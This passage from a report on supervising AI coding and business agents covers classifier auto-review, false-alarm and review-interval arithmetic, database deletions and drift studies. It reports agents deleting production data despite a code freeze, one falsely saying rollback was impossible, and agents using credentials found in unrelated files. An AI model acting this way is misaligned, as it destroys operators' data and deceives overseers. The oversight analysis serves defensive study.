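These figures can't show that the classifier caused the difference, because some users choose their mode based on risk. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Manual sessions therefore probably include more of the work that could cause serious harm.

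Suppose, as a made-up example, that serious unrequested harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of other flagged sessions, in both manual and auto mode. If 59% of flagged manual sessions but only 16% of flagged auto sessions involved live systems, the harm rates would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe.

The sampling may also distort the comparison, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at about 7 sessions in 10,000, compared with 6 in manual mode. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, because auto-mode sessions may run longer and give the agent more opportunities to do harm.

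Part of the gap is probably real, because the imbalance in the example is large and the classifier also did far better than people in the study of 1,053 testers. Nobody can tell from these data how large that part is. To find out, Anthropic would have to assign the mode randomly and count harm across all sessions.

### OpenAI's version, and how soon a person looks

OpenAI had released a similar scheme for Codex in April. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which sets technical limits on which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When an action would go beyond these limits, a separate reviewing agent decides whether to allow it. The feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, lists what this reviewer should block, including sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, weakening security settings and permanently destroying data.

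*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone. In a separate test on synthetic cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the reviewer caught 90.3%.

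OpenAI's Codex also has a fallback rule, which stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. Anthropic's limit of twenty blocks per session counts blocks however far apart they are, so a very long session could reach it through occasional false alarms. Those would almost never trigger Codex's ten-in-fifty limit, because it requires a high rate of denials.

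The code editor Cursor also has a version, which is now the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

An alert about something an agent has already done is more urgent than a request for approval. When Codex stops to ask, the action waits for the answer, so a slow reply delays the work without adding to the harm. OpenAI (2026) describes how its security staff handle alerts about completed actions. Software on an employee's computer reports unusual behaviour, an AI system examines the agent's logs to work out what the user had asked for, and the security team reviews that analysis. OpenAI doesn't say how long this takes, so the detection delay for actions that get past the reviewer is unknown, even when something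 else raises an alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous actions are so rare that even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 89% of dangerous actions, as it did with the testers' commands, but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 actions, it raises on average 0.89 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

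More generally, if p is the share of actions that are dangerous, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f).

If the classifier caught every dangerous action, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 0.88% to 0.99%. Lowering its false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise the share to 8.2%, or about one alarm in twelve.

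The table applies the formula to a team whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, for example in fifty sessions of 200 actions each. It assumes that someone spends five minutes reviewing every alarm.

| False-alarm rate | Alarms per day | Share that are real | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 0.9% | 8.4 hours |
| 0.4% | 41 | 2.2% | 3.4 hours |
| 0.1% | 11 | 8.2% | 54 minutes |
| 0.01% | 2 | 47% | 9 minutes |

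At 1%, reading the alarms is a full-time job, and a reviewer who approved every action without looking would be right 99 times out of 100. The same conditions originally produced reviewer fatigue. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of planted cancers when about 1% of cases had cancer. If a reviewer with that miss rate could overrule the classifier, the two together would stop only 62% of dangerous actions, compared with 89% if no one could overrule it. If the reviewer did no better than Anthropic's testers, the two together would stop 12%.

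At 0.1%, the team gets eleven alarms a day, and a careful person could read them all in a morning. But she would still be looking for something fairly rare. In experiments by Dewis and colleagues, targets that appeared in one display out of ten were rare enough for people to miss.

This arithmetic explains why the developers send a block back to the agent first. A false alarm then usually leads to one retry without interrupting the programmer, and a correct block stands even if nobody reads it. The sandbox helps by reducing the number of checks. The seven denials that Trębacz and colleagues describe are about 1% of the actions reviewed but 0.07% of all actions, so false alarms can't exceed 0.07% of the total. OpenAI therefore advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox's limits before they loosen the reviewer's standards.

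The figure of one dangerous action in 10,000 is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. If agents became ten times safer, fewer than one in 100 alarms from a classifier with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would again be real. As agents get safer, each alarm is therefore less likely to be real, unless the false-alarm rate falls at the same pace.

The classifier also misses some dangerous actions. If it catches 89% of them, the team in the table would have one go through without an alarm about every nine days. The interval could be much longer or shorter, because the miss rate varies with the kind of danger. It was 7% on a set of artificial attacks after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier with outside testers' help, and 54% on the vague requests that Yang and colleagues used. Unless somebody notices the damage, the team would find the missed actions only by checking work that the classifier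 had passed.

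## Actions that cannot be undone: deleted production databases

Reviewing an action after a classifier has allowed it limits the harm only if the harm is still growing or someone can repair it. When an agent deletes a production database, which holds the live records a business runs on, most of the damage may be done before anyone can review the deletion. Operators of several deleted databases have published accounts of what happened.

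### Three deletions and a near miss

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service that turns plain-language requests into software. He had declared a code freeze and, by SaaStr's account, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters to change nothing. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the database, which Replit used for both testing and the live app. The agent ran a command that deleted 1,206 records on executives and nearly 1,200 on companies.

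The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He got the data back, but heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he lost about 100 hours of work. Fortune (2025) lists the changes that Replit's chief executive announced, including separate databases for development and production and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's agent now reads production data through a read-only copy.

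Claude Code deleted the database behind DataTalks.Club's course platform on 26 February 2026 while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was at his computer. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The agent was setting up another website for him with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began to build duplicates of existing systems. He noticed the long list of new items, stopped the agent and told it to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file for comparison. The agent loaded it, which put the live course platform back on Terraform's list, and then proposed a single "terraform destroy" command as the cleaner way to finish. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let the agent run the command.

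The command deleted two and a half years of students' work along with the automatic snapshots. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, restores one every day as a test, and runs every Terraform command himself after reading the plan. He had in effect reviewed the command that deleted the data too, but he read the agent's reason for running it. A list of what it would delete would have shown him the mistake.

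The third deletion hit PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent in the code editor Cursor was working in a test environment when it ran into mismatched login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. An access token works like a password for programs. Crane had created this one to manage web addresses, but it gave access to his whole account. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

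Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the detection delay was very short, but the data was already gone. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. The next morning, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

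Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, while the same request from a program took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both and delays the deletion of backups as well. Crane complained that customers could not restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that more limited tokens existed, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

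*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) points out that instructions did not stop the agent in any of these cases, and that a layer the agent could not reach saved the data each time. But *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, describes the loss of a finished season and months of work. Of the incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* with a known outcome, 40% ended in permanent loss, although people may be more likely to report a loss than a successful recovery.

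In the near miss on Anthropic's computing cluster, the classifier stopped commands that would have killed processes on about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs, and deleted training jobs that were still running. If they had run, a person reading the log a minute later could only have restarted the jobs, from their last saved state if there was one.

### Why more frequent review doesn't reduce an immediate loss

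A fault can cause an immediate loss, L, which is complete as soon as the action runs, and a further loss of d per day until someone discovers the fault. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS caused mostly immediate loss. The disruption to the rental companies grew until the data was restored, but faster discovery could have shortened it by ten minutes at most. A refund agent that skips eligibility checks causes almost all of its harm through daily loss, because each wrong payment is small and more follow every day.

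Suppose faults start at random, on average r per day, and someone reviews the agent's work every h days at a cost of c per review. (Here c is a cost, not a catch rate.) If every review finds any fault that is present, the average fault runs for half an interval, so

daily cost = c/h + r × (L + d × h/2).

A longer interval saves on reviews but lets each fault run longer. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to h is zero, that is, where −c/h² + rd/2 = 0. This gives

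best interval = √(2c / (r × d)).

L does not appear in the answer because immediate losses come to r × L a day whether reviews happen hourly or once a year. More frequent review after the fact therefore cannot reduce them.

For example, suppose a review costs $200, a fault starts once every 100 days on average, and each fault costs $4,000 for each day it runs. The best interval between reviews is then √10 days, or about 3.2. If each fault also destroys $50,000 of data at once, the average cost rises by $500 a day, however often people review the agent.

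| Time between reviews | Reviews, per day | Growing loss, per day | Immediate loss, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $4,800 | $1 | $500 | $5,301 |
| 1 day | $200 | $20 | $500 | $720 |
| 3.2 days | $63 | $63 | $500 | $626 |
| 7 days | $29 | $140 | $500 | $669 |
| 14 days | $14 | $280 | $500 | $794 |

Nobody knows r or d precisely for a real agent, but the formula works with rough guesses. Reviewing every two days or every five, instead of every 3.2, raises the combined cost of reviews and growing loss from $126 to only $140 a day. Because of the square root, an agent needs review only twice as often if it goes wrong four times as often, or if its faults do damage four times as fast, perhaps because it has wider permissions.

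Reviewers who miss faults should review more often, provided that the next review has a fresh chance of catching what the last one missed. If each review catches 50% of the faults present, the average fault lasts 1.5 review intervals instead of 0.5, and the best interval falls to 1.8 days. The formula also assumes that faults start suddenly, so gradual drift needs a different calculation.

### Approving only the irreversible actions

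A check can reduce L only if it happens before the action. Suppose the agent in the example takes 1,000 actions a day and each approval costs $5, roughly five minutes of an engineer's time. Requiring approval for every action would cost $5,000 a day, while even a reviewer who caught every mistake would prevent an immediate loss of only $500 a day.

If only eight of those actions are irreversible, having a reviewer approve just those costs $40 a day. Assuming that all the faults behind the immediate loss are among the eight, she saves $500 a day multiplied by her catch rate. Approval saves more than it costs if she catches more than 8% of the faults. The testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment caught only 13.6%, but that would have been enough.

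The case for human approval is weaker if a classifier checks the actions first. A classifier that stops 89% of the faults leaves $55 a day of immediate loss, and a reviewer would have to catch 73% of the remaining faults to justify her cost of $40 a day. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. At that rate, adding human approval to the classifier pays only if a fault causes more than about $700,000 of immediate loss. The threshold is probably lower, because a reviewer who sees a few well-explained requests a day should do better than testers clicking through a long session.

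In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, 0.8% of agents' tool calls, or eight in every 1,000, appeared irreversible. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 calls from customers using its models through the public programming interface. Claude then classified each call from its context, including the agent's instructions and the preceding conversation.

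The true share could be well above or below 0.8%. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, and Claude often could not tell a real action from a test. Claude also judged each call separately, so it could not assess the combined effect of several calls. It may also be impossible to tell from a single call whether a deletion is final. Until April 2026, for example, a Railway volume deleted on the website could be restored, but one deleted through the programming interface could not.

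People's ratings of reversibility also differ from those produced by written rules. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how far someone can undo their effects. One of them then reviewed 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Of these ratings, 75 matched the original label and 67 placed the tool in a class that was harder to undo.

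The average also combines very different agents. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit dozens of files before it does anything irreversible. The refund agent pays out money or writes to a customer in almost every case, which makes far more than 0.8% of its actions irreversible. Having a person approve all 2,000 cases a week at $5 each would cost the shop $10,000 a week, and many of the refunds are worth less than the $5 review.

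AWS already recommends sorting actions this way. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets low-risk, reversible actions run freely, notifies an operator of medium-risk ones, and holds high-risk or irreversible ones for approval. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* adds that fixed rules should sort the actions, because hostile text could cause a language model to classify a dangerous request as harmless. It also recommends that an action normally be blocked if nobody answers the approval request.

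The approval step has to be one the agent cannot bypass. At PocketOS, the agent sent its request directly to Railway with a token it had found, so a confirmation box on Railway's website did not stop it. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner, for destructive operations. Kaya and colleagues' experiments suggest that found credentials are an uncommon but real risk. When the researchers restricted agents' access and left an administrator's password in a database table, the agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials.

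### Making irreversible actions reversible

An operator can also reduce L by changing the system the agent acts on. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without another person's help. It also requires that no outsider has already seen or acted on the change. In the PocketOS case, Railway had a copy of the data, but Crane could not restore it himself, and his customers had spent a weekend working without their bookings.

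A deleted database can be restored from a backup, but the backup needs to be somewhere the agent cannot delete it. Kaya and colleagues used a script, with no AI model involved, to make 22 typical mistakes on four database programs. The minimum backup that each program's vendor recommends restored every protected row that the mistakes had destroyed. The researchers also gave small AI models tasks such as freeing disk space, without preparing any backup. The share of trials in which protected rows were permanently lost ranged from none of 432 on Apache Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before emptying or deleting a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The MySQL figure may be too high because the test set-up had cleared MySQL's change log. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy stored in the same database as the original.

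In the worked example, a tested backup that cut the immediate loss from $50,000 to $1,000 would reduce the expected immediate loss to $10 a day. Spending $40 a day on approvals would then be wasteful even with a perfect reviewer, and the operator could go back to reviewing every 3.2 days. But in Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring an old copy also erased the legitimate changes made since, so the later a mistake is found, the more is lost in undoing it.

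Delaying a deletion gives people time to cancel it, but somebody has to notice the mistake before the delay ends. With a 48-hour delay and a review every two days, a reviewer sees every deletion while she can still reverse it. This eliminates the $500 a day lost to faulty deletions that become final, leaving $140 a day for reviews and losses that grow until a review catches them. If she still reviewed every 3.2 days, about 37% of faulty deletions would become final before she saw them, at a cost of $184 a day. With a seven-day delay, she could review every 3.2 days and still see every deletion in time to reverse it.

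An automatic message to the owner whenever a deletion is scheduled would take less review time than either, since it triggers a review only when there is a deletion to cancel. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for this message, because in at least 20% of the trials in which Kaya and colleagues' agents caused damage, the agents left no usable account of it, mostly because they ran out of turns first.

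Spending limits cap losses but don't reverse them. The refund agent's $50 limit keeps any one mistake small, but at 2,000 cases a week it would still allow $100,000 of wrong payments a week. A limit on the daily total would cap the combined loss, and reaching it could trigger a review. Staged release also limits the damage from one mistake. If the shop wants its agent to email 40,000 customers about a new returns policy, it can email 400 first and have someone read the replies before the rest go out, so that a wrong promise reaches only 1% of the customers.

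Some effects happen outside the systems the operator controls. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that cancelling a tool call does not remove data someone has already copied. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that very few systems can reverse external effects such as payments. If the refund agent emails one customer's address to another, the shop can't undo that with a backup or a delay on its database. It has to stop the email before it is sent, or keep the agent from seeing addresses it doesn't need.

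## How long a review stays valid: an interviewing agent checked every two weeks

A review of past work shows how reliable an agent was when it did that work. As the agent drifts, the result becomes a poorer guide to its current behavior. Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly this happens for Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video for micro1, a company that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. Zara conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week during the study, and a fault in any of them could spoil somebody's application.

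From late March to late August 2026, reviewers watched and scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. They scored each recording on nine groups of checks, such as response delays, interruptions and frozen video, and flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or sound badly out of sync with the picture. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index and measured changes in it in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores of individual recordings vary. They also had a log of code changes, which included three releases that affected the agent's behaviour, and daily counts of support tickets from May onwards.

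micro1's *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026), an event announcement, lists Esposito as the company's chief economist, so he has an interest in the results. The study does include unflattering ones, such as a rise in critical failures after a release in April.

### Two reviewers and a hidden improvement

The agent's average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month over the five months. A manager who looked only at this average would have concluded that the engineers had achieved nothing.

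But the mix of reviewers had changed. One woman did all the scoring until 21 May, when a second reviewer joined and took over about half of the recordings. Within the same batches, his scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below hers. By 10 August he was scoring 43% of the batch, which lowered the overall average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations. Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent improved by 0.48 standard deviations on the first reviewer's scale, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole study, the agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations on her scale.

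Zhang and Esposito could make this correction because the two reviewers overlapped. Both scored interviews by the same agent from about the same dates, so the gap between their averages within a batch reflects how they score, provided that neither was given harder interviews. Adding that gap to the second reviewer's scores puts all the scores on one scale. If the first reviewer had left on the day he started, nobody could have told whether the drop in scores came from him or from the agent. The first reviewer worked on every batch, so her scores alone provide a check. They rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, close to the 0.102 for all reviewers' corrected scores.

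A single correction for strictness would not have been enough. The second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than the first about delays, but he scored the structure of the conversation almost the same and flagged fewer critical failures. The overall gap between them varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, so the correction is more reliable for a trend over months than for any one batch. It also can't show which reviewer is right, and if both had become more lenient together, the agent would have appeared to improve.

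Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer on all batches. They would also treat a new version of an AI judge as a new reviewer. At the refund shop, a second employee should therefore start by reviewing several weeks' samples alongside the first instead of replacing her.

The support tickets give some independent evidence that the agent improved. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The number of interview tickets stayed roughly flat while the number of interviews about doubled. But the mix of applicants also changed over the summer, and some groups may complain more readily than others.

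### How uncertainty grows between reviews

In Zhang and Esposito's model, the agent's reliability is a number that nobody can observe directly. Apart from deliberate repairs, it changes each week by a random amount that averages zero and has variance q. The weekly changes are independent, so their variances add up, and after s weeks without a review the total change has variance q × s. Its typical size is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, or √(q × s). Reliability therefore typically changes twice as much over four weeks as over one.

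A review reduces the uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it, because reviewers see only a sample. If the scores of individual recordings have variance σ², the average of n recordings has a sampling variance of R = σ²/n. Suppose the firm's estimate of the agent's reliability has variance P just before the review. Combining that estimate with the new scores gives

variance after the review = 1 / (1/P + 1/R).

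This is smaller than either P or R. The variance then grows by q each week until the next review.

Suppose q is 0.01 and the firm scores 200 recordings every two weeks. Individual scores in the study had a standard deviation of 0.89, so R is 0.89²/200, or about 0.004. Once the schedule has run for a while, the variance of the firm's estimate is about 0.003 just after each review and 0.023 just before the next. The typical error therefore grows from 0.06 to 0.15 standard deviations over the two weeks between reviews, then falls again at the next one.

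### The best interval under drift

Uncertainty costs the firm money because it may repair something that works or leave a fault alone. The model assumes that this cost is proportional to the variance, at k dollars a week for each unit of variance. If a review costs c and takes place every h weeks, and P₀ is the variance just after a review, then the average variance between reviews is P₀ + qh/2. The total is

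weekly cost = c/h + k × (P₀ + qh/2).

If P₀ hardly depends on h, the cost is lowest where −c/h² + kq/2 = 0, which gives

best interval = √(2c / (k × q)).

This has the same form as the formula for sudden faults, because in both cases the expected loss per week grows in proportion to the time since the last review.

Suppose a review costs $1,000, k is $50,000 and q is 0.01. Misjudging the agent by 0.1 standard deviations then costs $500 a week, and the best interval between reviews is √(2,000/500), or two weeks. As with sudden faults, the exact interval matters little. Reviews plus the uncertainty that builds up between them cost $1,000 a week if the agent is reviewed every two weeks, and $1,250 if it is reviewed every week or every four weeks. If q were four times as large, the best interval would be one week.

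The formula is a good approximation when R is small compared with qh, the variance that drift adds between reviews. In the example, R is 0.004 and qh is 0.02. Minimising the full cost, including the effect of h on P₀, gives an interval of 1.95 weeks, compared with 2 weeks from the formula. If each review covered only 20 recordings but still cost $1,000, the best interval would be about ten days, because each result would be noisier and the firm would need to combine more of them.

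The model also assumes that an error twice as large costs four times as much, and that the firm can immediately fix any problem it finds. The cost assumption is reasonable for small changes in quality, but much less so for an agent that can delete a database, because one lapse could cost more than years of slightly worse service.

### Useful for about five weeks

Zhang and Esposito estimated q from how much the corrected index moved between batches, beyond what sampling error would explain. They put a typical week's movement at 0.075 standard deviations, or 0.086 when they left out the changes across the three releases. The agent's reliability therefore moved about as fast when no release was logged as when one was. The largest single jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came around 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent release.

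Several things could explain this movement. The engineers may have changed settings that the code log doesn't cover, or the vendor may have updated a model without renaming it. The mix of applicants also changed, with software jobs rising from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. The data aren't enough to tell these causes apart, but none of them would have appeared in the firm's log.

Zhang and Esposito then asked how long the firm could go without a review before its uncertainty became as large as a change it would care about. They chose 0.20 standard deviations, the change in the index around the April release, which was the largest of the three. Their forecasts imply that the variance just after the last batch was about 0.003. The time until the uncertainty reaches 0.20 is therefore

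(0.20² − 0.003) / 0.086² = 5 weeks.

After five weeks, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest release had happened. The five weeks ran from the date of the interviews, and reviewers typically signed off their scores a week later, so the firm had only about four weeks to use them.

The estimate is very imprecise because 14 batches are too few to estimate a variance well. The 95% range runs from 1 to 21 weeks. The table compares the useful life of a review with the best interval across this range, using illustrative costs of $1,000 for c and $50,000 for k.

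| Typical movement in a week | Useful life of a review | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.041 (low end of the range) | 21 weeks | 4.9 weeks |
| 0.086 (best estimate) | 5 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 0.180 (high end of the range) | 1 week | 1.1 weeks |

The square root again makes the best interval vary less than the useful life, so a rough estimate of drift is enough to choose a schedule.

A more serious problem is that reliability seems to have changed in a few steps, whereas the model assumes that the index moves a little every week. When Zhang and Esposito also left out the jump around 1 June, the best estimate of the remaining drift was zero, though the data are too sparse to rule out substantial movement. The five weeks should therefore not be read as a gradual loss of validity, since one step could make a review out of date the day after it. The rate of critical failures changed more gradually.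 Uncertainty about it would be 1.9 percentage points after four weeks without a review and 2.9 after twelve, while the rate itself varied by only about four points during the whole study.

The index could also improve while critical failures became more common. Around the April release, the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the critical-failure rate also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. A defect in the recording software may have caused some of these apparent failures. Even so, a firm that watched only the index would have considered the release a success and missed the rise in critical failures. Zhang and Esposito advise reporting each group of checks separately.

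They did not calculate the best interval for Zara, because they didn't know the cost of a batch or of the uncertainty. Payroll records give a rough idea of the cost of a batch. micro1 paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 every two weeks, though this also covered reviewing 910 recordings of versions still in testing. With the best estimate of q, a two-week interval would be right if k were about $240,000. Misjudging the agent by 0.20 standard deviations would then cost nearly $10,000 a week, or between 10 and 30 cents per interview. That seems plausible for a company whose business depends on these interviews, so reviewing every two weeks was probably not excessive.

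### Reviews that nobody can act on

All of these calculations assume that the firm acts on the results. Zhang and Esposito prove that in their model a review has no value if the firm cannot adjust its repairs in response, either because nobody has time to make them or because it has fixed its repair schedule in advance. The firm then loses what it spends on reviews, however often it reviews and however many recordings it scores.

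One of their examples shows how the value depends on the capacity for repairs. An agent has two suspected faults, only one of which is real, with equal odds for each. The real fault costs about $10,000, and each repair costs about $1,000.

- A team with no time for repairs gains nothing from a review.
- A team with time for one repair gains $4,000 on average by guessing and $9,000 if a review identifies the real fault, so the review is worth $5,000.
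- A team with time for both repairs gains $8,000 without a review and $9,000 with one. The review is worth $1,000, the price of the unnecessary repair.

Reviews are therefore most useful to a team that can fix some of an agent's problems but not all. A firm that can't repair an agent can still act on a review if it can switch the agent off or narrow its permissions.

At micro1, new findings arrived about every two weeks, but the firm released changes to the live agent only three times in five months. This suggests that the firm found problems faster than it could fix them, in which case more frequent reviews might have added little. However, it may simply have preferred to bundle its changes.

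The study can't show that the reviews caused the improvement. No entry in the change log cites a finding, and code changes didn't cluster in the days after reviewers signed off on a batch. The lack of clustering is weak evidence, though, because the test for it detected the link only 37% of the time in simulations where every code change followed a finding.

Reviews may have been most useful before release. In May and June, reviewers' average overall impression of a version in testing fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 2.9, but real applicants never experienced that decline. The records don't show whether the reviews or the engineers' own tests kept it from reaching them. Scores on the nine groups of checks hardly changed during the decline, so a reviewer who only filled in the checklist would have missed most of it.

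### Other measurements over weeks and months

No other study in this report had people score the same working agent repeatedly. But researchers have measured how often the models behind agents change, and Anthropic has published the dates of several faults in its services.

For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the next piece of text. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a large, sudden shift suggests that someone has changed the model or the system that runs it.

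Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, the model behind an agent built on one endpoint would change about every 14 months. The rate varied widely between providers, from 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks to none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked four of the providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

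A follow-up by members of the same group, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), found more frequent changes. Its method doesn't need the probabilities, which most endpoints don't return. Instead, it looks for inputs on which a model is evenly split between two or more answers, because even a tiny change to the model then makes one of them more likely. Of 53 endpoints monitored for 23 days, eight showed a lasting change, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the earlier rate, but the sample consisted of cheap endpoints and may not represent what most businesses use. One of the eight changes was confirmed by the provider's public log, which showed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

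Neither study measured whether the changes made any agent worse, so their rates can't be used as q. Their methods are better suited to triggering reviews. Hourly monitoring cost an estimated $0.14 to $0.52 per endpoint per year, far less than one human review. A detected change would give the operator a reason to score a fresh sample immediately.

Faults in the software around a model can also make an agent worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that hurt Claude Code in March and April 2026, while the company's direct service for developers was unaffected. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning. Users soon complained, and the company reversed the change after 34 days. For 15 days from 26 March, a bug repeatedly erased the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions. An instruction to keep answers short lowered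 coding quality for four days in April.

Anthropic had announced the lower reasoning setting to users, but the bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The company's internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and it says users' reports helped identify them. A customer who reviewed the agent's work every 14 days would have done at least two reviews during the 34-day problem and at least one during the 15-day problem, but would have had only about a 29% chance of doing one during the four-day problem. Each review would also have needed a sample large enough to distinguish the fault from ordinary variation.

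Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes similar delays in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs lasted between about a week and a month. One bug initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers, but after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, that share reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and planned to run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

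These cases probably understate how long faults last, since companies can only publish dates for faults they find. But they fit Zhang and Esposito's finding that an agent can change noticeably within weeks with no release in its operator's log.

### Drift within a long session

Other research measures drift within a single session, by the number of steps or amount of text instead of weeks. Its results can't be used to set a calendar interval, because a coding agent might take hundreds of steps in one night, while a refund agent that starts each case afresh might never have a long session.

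*Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, tested whether agents kept to their assigned goal over more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. All of the agents tended to drift to some degree when the task required them to adapt over a long period and their surroundings pushed them towards another goal. Newer agents are better at resisting drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents running a simulated investment fund mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but when they were given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted the same way. So if an agent passes its notes to the next session, drift that starts in one session could continue for weeks.

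*ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organisations did not reliably keep their trained helpful-assistant style during long coding sessions. Compacting the conversation, which shortens its history to save space, did not reliably restore that style, but a single corrective exchange did. The main results come from one representative session, and a change of style doesn't necessarily make the code worse.

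*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured accuracy directly, using artificial tasks with known answers. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two steps, but with sixteen steps none succeeded more than a third of the time. Across the longer tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which were far behind the leading models by late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. Shortening the agent's history made the decline steeper, so operators who delete history to save money risk the same effect.

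*Drift No More?* (2025) argues that drift over a conversation can level off. If an agent's reliability did the same over months, the uncertainty would eventually stop growing too, and an old review would never become completely useless. Fourteen batches from one agent are too few to tell whether this happens.

An operator can address drift within a session by restarting the agent, restating its instructions, or scheduling a check after a certain number of steps. A Friday review of the refund agent would come too late to correct a session that goes wrong and ends on Monday, but the reviewer could check a random sample of steps from long sessions to see whether the later steps are worse.

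### A simulation is not a measurement

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, simulated 847 workflows to model how groups of agents might behave, and reports much more alarming figures. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems had a success rate of 50.6%, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, and none come from deployed agents.

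The simulation may still help operators decide what to monitor, such as changes in which tools an agent chooses or how often people have to correct it, but it can't supply a value of q for the interval formula. To get that value, an operator has to score an agent's real work several times, with reviewers who overlap.

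## Matching the interval to the speed of harm: nuclear inspections

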